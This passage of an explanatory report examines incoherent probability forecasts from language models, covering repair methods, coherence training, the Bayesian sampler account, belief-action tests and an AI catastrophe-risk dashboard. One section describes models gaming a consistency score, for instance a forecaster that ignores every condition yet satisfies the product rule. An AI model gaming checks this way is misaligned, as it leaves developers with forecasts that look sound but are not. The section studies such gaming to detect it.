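These repairs are reasonable if the direct answer of 0.9 was about right. If the joint probability was right instead, least squares makes it worse and keeps the bad direct answer. The proof about Brier scores doesn't rule this out, because the answers that satisfy the product rule don't form a convex set. Averaging coherent answers can give incoherent ones, as it did for the forecaster with good-year and bad-year sessions. If unemployment reaches 15% and shares don't fall, for example, least squares raises the total squared error from 1.790 to 1.798.

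Asking more questions doesn't fix this on its own. Suppose the forecaster also gives X without Y a probability of 0.009. Its probabilities for X, for X with Y and for X without Y now agree, and only the direct conditional is inconsistent with them. Least squares still leaves the conditional at 0.90 and changes the other three answers instead, cutting the probability of X without Y from 0.009 to 0.0006.

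A researcher could adjust an answer more if it varies more when the question is reworded. This is better than treating all errors as equally likely, but a forecaster can give the same wrong answer to every wording. There is also no general rule about which answer to trust, since Potash found that the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash but not for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Experiments with projection on ordinary questions have had mixed results. When Dragonevskiy applied it to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases.

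### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a repair called ArbitrageForecaster on top of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. For each question, it:

1. writes related questions that a probability rule links to the original, such as its opposite
2. asks the base model for a probability for each
3. finds the prices at which a bettor would make the largest guaranteed profit against those answers
4. returns the bettor's price for the original question.

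ArbitrageForecaster's final answers can be inconsistent with each other, even though the bettor's prices are always consistent within one set of questions. Suppose the base model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the original question, ArbitrageForecaster compares 50% with 60% and returns about 55%. When asked the first paraphrase, it compares 60% with 70% and returns about 65%.

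Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the repair to its own output, up to four times. This takes a lot of computation, since four levels of a two-question check can require 16 answers from the base model. Repeating the repair made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used in the repair, most for opposites, then for paraphrases, and least for total probability. Using opposites and paraphrases together improved consistency on both.

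However, the forecaster didn't reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other rules. Paleka and colleagues call these runs preliminary, and the base model is old. Still, the repair adds no new information about the world, so there was little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy.

They didn't try their method on the product rule. Applying it there gives a conditional probability of 0.75 (last row of the table above). That is a larger correction than least squares makes, but it would still be a poor answer if the true probability were 0.1.

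### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to repair inconsistent forecasts by considering the explanation given for each. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones to form a set, which averaged about seven questions. GPT-5.1 searched the news and answered each question separately, giving a probability and a short explanation. The small model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, then read all the questions, probabilities and explanations in the set and gave a revised probability for each question.

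The training put about equal penalties on inaccurate forecasts, violations of the probability rules, and large departures from GPT-5.1's original answers. On 1,587 later questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule.

Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method and compared it with simpler ones. Negative numbers are improvements:

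| Method | Brier score | Violations: opposites and partitions | Violations: nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| No explanations from GPT-5.1 | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |
| No penalty for violations | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
| Plain average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
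| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The gains in accuracy and consistency seem to come from different parts of the method. Without the explanations, the model removed nearly as many violations but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Removing the penalty for violations left accuracy unchanged but made the forecasts much less consistent. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question did not significantly change accuracy either. So the gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from reading the evidence rather than from making the forecasts agree.

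The last row is the clearest warning. GPT-5.1 removed every violation when told to, and its forecasts became less accurate.

The method covers opposites, partitions and nested events, but not conditional questions. Adding the product rule would not be enough to extend it to unlikely conditions. Its penalty for an event and its opposite is the squared difference between their total and 1, so answers of 50% and 60% receive a penalty of 0.01. The same kind of penalty for the unemployment example would be (0.009 − 0.001)² = 0.000064, about 156 times smaller. The accuracy part of the training would hardly help, since most of the conditional questions would be void. The third penalty would favour changing the small probabilities rather than the conditional one, as least squares does.

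The explanations could still be very useful, because projection uses only the numbers. For example, the explanation for 0.9 might be that recessions hurt company profits, while the explanation for the low joint probability might be that unemployment of 15% would probably follow a pandemic and bring large government support. A model given both explanations can identify that the second is based on how the condition would arise.

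### Asking for related answers together

FutureSearch tries to prevent conflicts between forecasts instead of repairing them, by forecasting both branches of a conditional question in one run with a single rationale. This should make comparing the two forecasts more useful, because different news articles or assumptions can't explain the difference between them.

The product rule doesn't test this kind of consistency. The probability axioms allow any pair of values for F(Y given X) and F(Y given not X), so these two forecasts can't contradict each other until the forecaster also states F(X), F(Y) or a joint probability. If it states those in the same session, it can make them consistent by multiplying. For example, after answering 0.01 for F(X) and 0.9 for F(Y given X), it can give 0.009 for the joint probability without considering whether 0.9 was sensible.

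Asking for related forecasts together reduced incoherence in some earlier experiments, so users may still want to do it, but a test of the forecaster needs separate sessions. A researcher can test grouping as a repair by varying the other questions in the group. Suppose the forecaster is asked how likely share prices are to fall if unemployment reaches 15%. It answers 0.9 when the group includes a question about banks, and 0.5 when it includes one about pandemics. The forecasts within each group may be coherent, but the forecaster has no stable estimate of how 15% unemployment would affect share prices.

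### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes penalizing a model during training by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its inconsistent forecasts. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing how any question turned out, so a developer could generate unlimited practice questions. Andrews hasn't trained a model this way, and suggests the penalty only as an addition to other training signals.

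With unlikely conditions, this penalty would also push in an unhelpful direction. In the unemployment example, the profit per $1 ticket is F(X) × F(Y given X) − F(X and Y), or 0.008. Changing each answer by 0.1 in log-odds, in the direction that helps, has these effects:

| Answer changed | Reduction in profit |
|---|---|
| F(X), downwards | 0.00085 |
| F(X and Y), upwards | 0.00011 |
| F(Y given X), downwards | 0.00009 |

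Training tends to change whatever reduces the penalty fastest, so the model would mostly learn to give the condition an even lower probability, F(X). Penalising the log-odds gap between the direct and implied conditionals would put almost equal pressure on all three answers. This removes the bias towards lowering F(X) but still doesn't show which answer is wrong.

Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a bettor, using ordinary statements. The model learned to answer factual questions and was penalized for any profit the bettor could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation, or on one statement in two formats. The typical profit on negations fell from 0.24 per dollar to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the final model did no better than chance on simple reasoning questions. Dragonevskiy found that some collapsed models gave 50% to everything,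 while others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

Adding a penalty for errors on statements with known answers largely solved the problem. Eight of ten runs then met the standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and average accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without the bettor. The same settings worked less well on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs fell to 51%. Extreme conditional queries lack known answers, but simulated worlds could supply them.

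Other methods train a model to give consistent answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while showing them their previous answers. Those answers contained no new evidence, but the models' probabilities still drifted over about the first five answers before settling.

Kim and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to start with beliefs closer to those they would end up with. Drift fell substantially, but calibration didn't always improve. On a set of science exam questions, the average gap between the 8-billion-parameter model's confidence and its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points when asked normally. After training, it was 8.4 points with five sample answers in the prompt and 19.4 points with one. They note that the method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not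 they are correct. It also deals with one question at a time, so a model could settle on a probability of 0.9 for Y given X and 0.001 for X and Y.

The most ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would estimate probabilities for statements about the world without having goals of its own. It could answer directly or average over possible explanations, which for 15% unemployment might include a pandemic and a banking crisis. The same predictor would estimate how likely each explanation is and what would follow from it, and training would penalise it if those probabilities were inconsistent.

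Only the probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule, given the system's starting assumptions and its data, would minimise the training objective, whereas a penalty for Dutch books would accept any coherent answers. The data would also separate facts from claims, so "an economist wrote that shares will fall" would count as evidence about what the economist wrote, not directly as evidence that shares will fall.

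These are requirements for a system that LawZero hasn't yet built. Bengio and colleagues accept that even successful training could produce wrong probabilities if the data were too thin or the starting assumptions poor. Both are serious concerns for conditions with few precedents. They also argue that, with enough computation, the chance that the system is asked a question on which it is confident without good reason would shrink towards zero. That is less reassuring for extreme conditions if questions about them are a tiny share of those it is asked.

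### Passing the test without forecasting better

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency score may learn to raise the score without improving its forecasts. Checking the product rule catches a model that answers 50% to everything, but not one that ignores every condition. Suppose such a model gives a fall in share prices a probability of 0.30, and gives the same 0.30 when told to suppose 15% unemployment. It then multiplies 0.30 by 0.01, its probability of 15% unemployment, to get a joint probability of 0.003. These forecasts satisfy the product rule, total probability and Bayes' rule exactly, and the bettor's profit and the log-odds gap are both zero. Of the questions proposed earlier, only those whose answers follow logically from the condition would expose the model. For example, it might give 10% unemployment a probability of 0.04 after being told to suppose 15%.

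Developers can make gaming harder by keeping some rules out of training. They might train on opposites, partitions and nested events, then test on the product rule and the odds form of Bayes' rule. These tests matter because training on some rules may not improve coherence on others. Dragonevskiy found that training on negations and question formats also reduced incoherence in chains of comparisons, such as whether A is older than C if A is older than B and B is older than C. In the first experiment, though, it had no clear effect on statements joined by "and", which the product rule uses.

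The test conditions should also be ones that the forecaster hasn't seen in training. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes an attempt to make models consistent when they judge whether a case satisfies several rules at once. Training on examples of consistent reasoning generalised poorly to new scenarios. A forecaster trained on hundreds of questions about recessions might likewise learn to answer consistently about recessions but still give inconsistent forecasts about a volcanic eruption that closes European airspace for a year.

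Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training, or having an adversary look for questions that the model will get wrong. Andrews also suggests having a second model write the problems. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version in which a small network divided its bets between real inconsistencies and decoys. The share it bet on real ones rose from about 50% to 75%, and training against this network worked about as well as training against a perfect bettor. An adversary for unlikely conditions would need a score that assumes the condition is met. Otherwise, it would learn to search among likely conditions, where the profits are larger.

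Testing with new rules and new conditions still can't detect a forecaster that consistently ignores conditions, because its answers are coherent. A researcher should therefore also check how much each condition changes the forecasts, and whether the repaired conditionals are closer to the truth in replays of a simulated world. In the simulated city's meltdown example, changing the conditional from 0.9 to 0.1 would satisfy the product rule, but would be a serious mistake if the city lost half its population in 510 of the 600 replays with a meltdown.

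## Deciding how far to trust the forecaster

If a forecaster's answers about 15% unemployment contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one or why. The forecaster's other answers may still be useful.

Passing a check is even weaker evidence. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues tested, and one that is certain of a single future can pass all ten. Passing an easy check is also weak evidence that a model will pass a harder one. Potash found that when current models assigned probabilities to a full list of possible explanations, the probabilities almost always added up to 1, even for models that did badly on the total probability rule.

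A long run of passes on hard questions gives more reason to trust a forecaster. If a forecaster passes all of 100 independent pairs of conditions, its failure rate on similar pairs is probably below 3%, since a forecaster with a 3% failure rate would pass all 100 only about one time in 20. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of pairs.

### Does a failure show an incoherent world model?

A failure does not prove that the forecaster lacks a single consistent picture of the world. The best evidence for that would be a gap between direct and implied conditionals that remains after averaging over wordings and grows as X becomes rarer. Nobody seems to have looked for this pattern yet, and a forecaster with perfectly coherent beliefs could also produce it.

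The reason comes from research on human judgment. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England, and the rest were mostly political or economic, such as Europe growing poorer and European unemployment rising above 20%. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

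F(A) + F(B and not A) − F(A or B).

When people answer such questions, the sums average about zero if they have as many added terms as subtracted ones. The sums are too high when there is one extra added term, and too high by about twice as much when there are two. The models showed much the same pattern, with smaller errors in larger models. Like people's answers, theirs also varied most between repeats when they were near 50%. The models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 2) are now old, so the explanation matters more than the size of the errors.

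Zhu and Griffiths favour an account called the *Bayesian sampler*. In this account, a person judges a probability by imagining N cases and counting those in which the event happens. Because a small sample can mislead, the person also adds β imaginary cases in which it happens and β in which it doesn't. If the underlying belief is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

This process raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, even when the underlying beliefs are coherent. No answer can be below β/(N + 2β), which is about 1% if N is 100 and β is 1. The table uses these values of N and β for a forecaster that really believes Y has a 10% chance given X.

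| Underlying probability of X | Average F(X) | Average F(X and Y) | Implied conditional | Average direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

The gap grows with the rarity of X, and averaging over more wordings wouldn't remove it. Yet the forecaster's beliefs are coherent in every row. (In an older account, people misread some of the imagined cases at random. Zhu and Griffiths found that the models' answers didn't clearly favour either account.)

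A researcher can test whether this explains a failure. If it does, F(X and Y) and F(X and not Y) should together exceed F(X) by the same amount on average, whether X is rare or ordinary. Call this amount b. The researcher can estimate b from ordinary questions and then recover the underlying probabilities:

underlying probability = (stated probability − b) / (1 − 2b).

If the corrected answers about rare conditions agree, the beliefs behind them were probably coherent. This explanation can't account for the forecaster's inconsistency in the unemployment example. The forecaster gave X and Y together a probability of 0.001, so b is at most 0.001. Any correction would lower its implied conditional probability below 0.1, further from its direct answer of 0.9.

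The forecaster may instead have understood the condition differently, for example by answering what 15% unemployment would cause. If so, the gap should shrink when the prompt states clearly that X has been observed.

The answers may also not reflect any stable belief. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs" and thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written.

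Averaging repeated runs made the answers more reliable. With a single run, differences between models and their settings accounted for 54% of the variance, and the rest was noise between runs. With an average of five runs, those differences accounted for 85%. But a model can reliably repeat a number it has read without being able to use it in reasoning. We should suspect this if the direct and implied conditionals don't rise and fall together across conditions, or if an irrelevant sentence changes the answers as much as an important fact does.

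The evidence that a forecaster has an incoherent world model would be strongest if every answer were stable, neither correction closed the gap, and related questions showed the same conflict. Suppose a forecaster answers as if there were a banking crisis when told to assume 15% unemployment, but as if there were a pandemic when asked about unemployment and share prices together. Its answers about house prices and bankruptcies should then conflict in ways that match those two scenarios. We could fairly say that it has two incompatible models of a slump, though its model of elections might still be sound.

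### Do decisions follow the stated probabilities?

Another way to find out what a forecaster believes is to have it make a choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a subjective probability is testable only if it has some connection to what the agent does.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested this connection in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, 2025). They took open questions from Metaculus and measured the probability each model assigned to "yes". They then gave the model a market probability and asked it to bet to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money. Most of the models could bet correctly in simple cases such as a fair coin.

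On the real questions, each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time in every version of the test. The GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been. Although the bets didn't follow the models' stated probabilities, they weren't random, since the direction of each model's bets was largely the same under both goals (a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90).

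Part of the mismatch may come from the prompt, which told the models that the market was fair. A model that treated the price as fair might see no advantage in either side, so its choice would mean little. Moving partway towards the market price wouldn't justify betting on the wrong side, though. A forecaster that starts at 70% and sees a price of 40% might reasonably drop to 50%, but should still bet on "yes".

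Pal and colleagues also used records from a diabetes study to test how well models update on new facts. Each model estimated whether a patient had diabetes from some of the measurements, then again after seeing the rest. The researchers compared the second estimate with the one Bayes' rule gives, based on the model's own estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. The mean squared difference was 0.06 for the best model and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, so the typical gap ranged from 24 to 50 percentage points across all the models. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. But the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so current forecasters would probably do much better.

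Good calibration didn't reliably predict consistent behaviour, and a model could be consistent in one setting but not in another. When a user challenged their answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best of the seven models at defending the answers they were confident in and giving up the others, but they did badly at betting.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It offered models contracts whose profit depended on whether they succeeded at a task, and their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated. Both results can be right, since a model's own success is a different subject from world events. Together they suggest checking the connection between stated probabilities and decisions for the kind of decision the forecaster will inform.

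A model's choices alone don't reveal what probability it assigns to an event. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains that agents with different beliefs can make the same choice if they also value the outcomes differently. A model might recommend heavy preparation for a market crash because it thinks a crash is likely, or because it thinks a crash would be terrible.

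A researcher can avoid this problem by offering the forecaster a choice of two tickets with the same prize. One pays $100 if share prices fall, and the other pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Both are void unless unemployment reaches 15%. The first ticket is the better choice at the forecaster's direct answer of 0.9, and the second is better at the implied 0.1. Because both tickets depend on the same condition, its rarity doesn't affect the choice. The choice would show which probability the forecaster acts on, though not which one is right. Nobody seems to have tried this with extreme conditions.

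### When the comparison with people helps

Incoherent probabilities alone are not a good reason to reject a forecaster, because people give them too and their forecasts can still be very useful. Superforecasters have a long record of outcomes on ordinary questions, and that record already reflects the effect of any inconsistencies in their forecasts. The best models now have a similar record. If a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to a few points more or less than 100%, but its forecasts keep proving accurate, the inconsistency is mostly a nuisance.

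The comparison between people and models is much less helpful for questions about unlikely conditions, because neither has a track record on them. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both. If experts' direct and implied answers also differed by a factor of nine, coherence would not be a reason for a ministry to prefer the experts.

People's errors may also be easier to average out than models' errors. In the survey that Kauk used for comparison, the middle 90% of AI researchers put the risk between 0% and 70%, while the middle 90% of models put it between 3.5% and 15.8%. Some of the models' agreement probably comes from shared training data, so asking ten models about an unlikely condition may give much less than ten independent opinions, and a ministry could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

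### A dashboard built on small probabilities

Some public forecasts already depend on small probabilities from language models. In September 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that tracks the risk of disasters. At launch it used GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research every week and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows the median of the four models' probabilities.

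The main questions are about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| By | Catastrophe from any cause | Catastrophe caused by AI | Implied chance that AI is the cause, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% | 25% |
| End of 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% | 43% |
| End of 2050 | 8.5% | 6% | 71% |
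| End of 2100 | 19% | 12.3% | 65% |

These figures pass two simple checks. The probability of a catastrophe caused by AI is never higher than that of one from any cause, and both probabilities rise with time. For a harder test using the last column, a researcher could ask the models, in separate sessions, to suppose that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 and to give the probability that AI caused it. A typical answer of 90% would conflict with the 43% in that column. The 12-month figure is too coarse for this test, because rounding alone allows anything from 11% to 43%.

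The check should use each model's own answers, because medians across models can break the product rule even when every model's answers satisfy it. The four models differ a lot, with forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

AIRO also includes forecasts of the risks if AI advances faster or slower than expected. Given a capability score at its own 75th percentile, each model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times its unconditional forecast. The condition is ordinary and the outcome is rare, so the total probability rule works well. If the same factor held on average across the upper half of possible scores, forecasts for the lower half would have to average 0.58 times the unconditional one. If they stayed at the unconditional 0.47%, the overall probability would have to be 0.57%. The difference is only a tenth of a percentage point but a fifth of the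 risk, so the ratio is again the better measure.

Given the 0.01% figure, at least one model must have answered 0.01% or less, so any lower limit on its answers is far below the 1% in the earlier table. For models like this, the kind of distortion in the Bayesian sampler would be too small to explain a large gap when X has a 1% chance.

None of this shows whether 0.47% is accurate, and the models tended to overestimate rare events in simulated cities, which is a reason for caution. Human experts on the institute's panel gave lower figures on similar questions, with 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that AIRO also forecasts smaller losses of life and money, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about the larger risks. But accuracy on smaller losses would be weaker evidence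 about the consequences of a catastrophe.

### Policy questions

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts like these. Forecasting models with access to the labs' code and research notes would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster if a lab deploys a model. Regulators would use the estimates as a trigger for action, without waiting for tests to reveal a dangerous capability.

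Such a trigger would need careful wording. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and would cause a disaster 5% of the time if deployed, while safe models never would. If labs hold back nine in ten of the dangerous models, the probability of a disaster given that a lab chooses to deploy a model is about 0.05%. If someone deployed a model regardless of what the lab thought of it, the probability would be 0.5%. A trigger set at 0.1% would go off if its wording referred to the second probability, but not if it referred to the first.

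Conditional forecasts can also become relevant sooner than expected. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts also said that safeguards, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back close to the original level. The forecasters didn't expect models to have these abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that models already had some of them. A government that had considered only the 0.3% estimate would have missed the higher risk and the suggested safeguards.

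Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Anthropic's model Claude (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

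One such surprise doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. In questions about AI progress, conditions that forecasters call unlikely may therefore come true more often than they predict.

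A surprise can also be strong evidence about other questions. Suppose a forecaster gave fast AI progress a 10% chance, and gave AI a 41% chance of solving a Millennium Problem if progress was fast and a 1% chance if it was slow. Together these give the 5% forecast. Once AI has solved one, the probability of fast progress should be 82%. If another milestone has a 60% chance under fast progress and a 5% chance under slow progress, its probability should rise from about 10% to 50%. A forecaster that treated the proof as a fluke and stayed near 10% would be seriously mistaken, and a question asked in the summer could have revealed the mistake.

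Researchers should record conditional forecasts even when the conditions seem unlikely. Most of these forecasts will be void because their conditions never occur, but the few that resolve can be compared with real events.

### Matching the use to the result

Whether a contradiction matters depends on the decision. Suppose a finance ministry could launch a rescue programme once unemployment reached 15%. The programme would cost $10 billion and save $40 billion if share prices then fell, so it would be worth launching if the probability of a fall was above 0.25. The direct answer of 0.9 is above that threshold and the implied answer of 0.1 is below it, so the ministry can't rely on the forecaster here. If the programme cost only $2 billion, the threshold would be 0.05, and the contradiction wouldn't matter because both answers are above it.

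If the ministry had to pay in advance, it would need the joint probability instead, and the two estimates of that are 0.001 and 0.009. A ranking of scenarios is usable if the direct and implied answers give the same order.

The table assumes that the forecaster has a good record on ordinary questions. X is the unlikely condition and W the ordinary one.

| Pattern of results | Ordinary forecasts | Ranking scenarios | Conditional numbers in a decision | What to do next |
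|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent gaps under both W and X | Reasonable one at a time; avoid combining them | Only if both sets of answers give the same order | No | Find out which rules fail, then try another forecaster |
| Gaps under X that disappear after correcting for noise | Reasonable | Reasonable with averaged answers | Only as a range | Add wordings and runs |
| Gap under X that closes when small probabilities are corrected | Reasonable, except for very small probabilities | Reasonable with corrected answers | Only if the corrected answers are accurate in replays | Estimate the correction from ordinary questions and test it on new ones |
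| Gap under X that closes when the question is clearer | Reasonable | Reasonable with the clearer wording | Only after an accuracy check | Decide whether the decision depends on observing X or causing it |
| Persistent gap under X that nothing closes | Reasonable | Only if both sets of answers give the same order | Only if every candidate number leads to the same choice | Have a person compare the explanations, and test similar cases in replays |
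| No gap, but the forecaster ignores the condition | Reasonable | No | No | Reword the condition; if that fails, use another forecaster |
| No gap and sensible use of the condition, but accuracy unknown | Reasonable | Reasonable | As one input, if the choice survives large errors | Run replays and record forecasts for later scoring |
| No gap, and accurate in replays | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable, with a margin for differences between simulation and reality | Retest with new conditions and after each model update |
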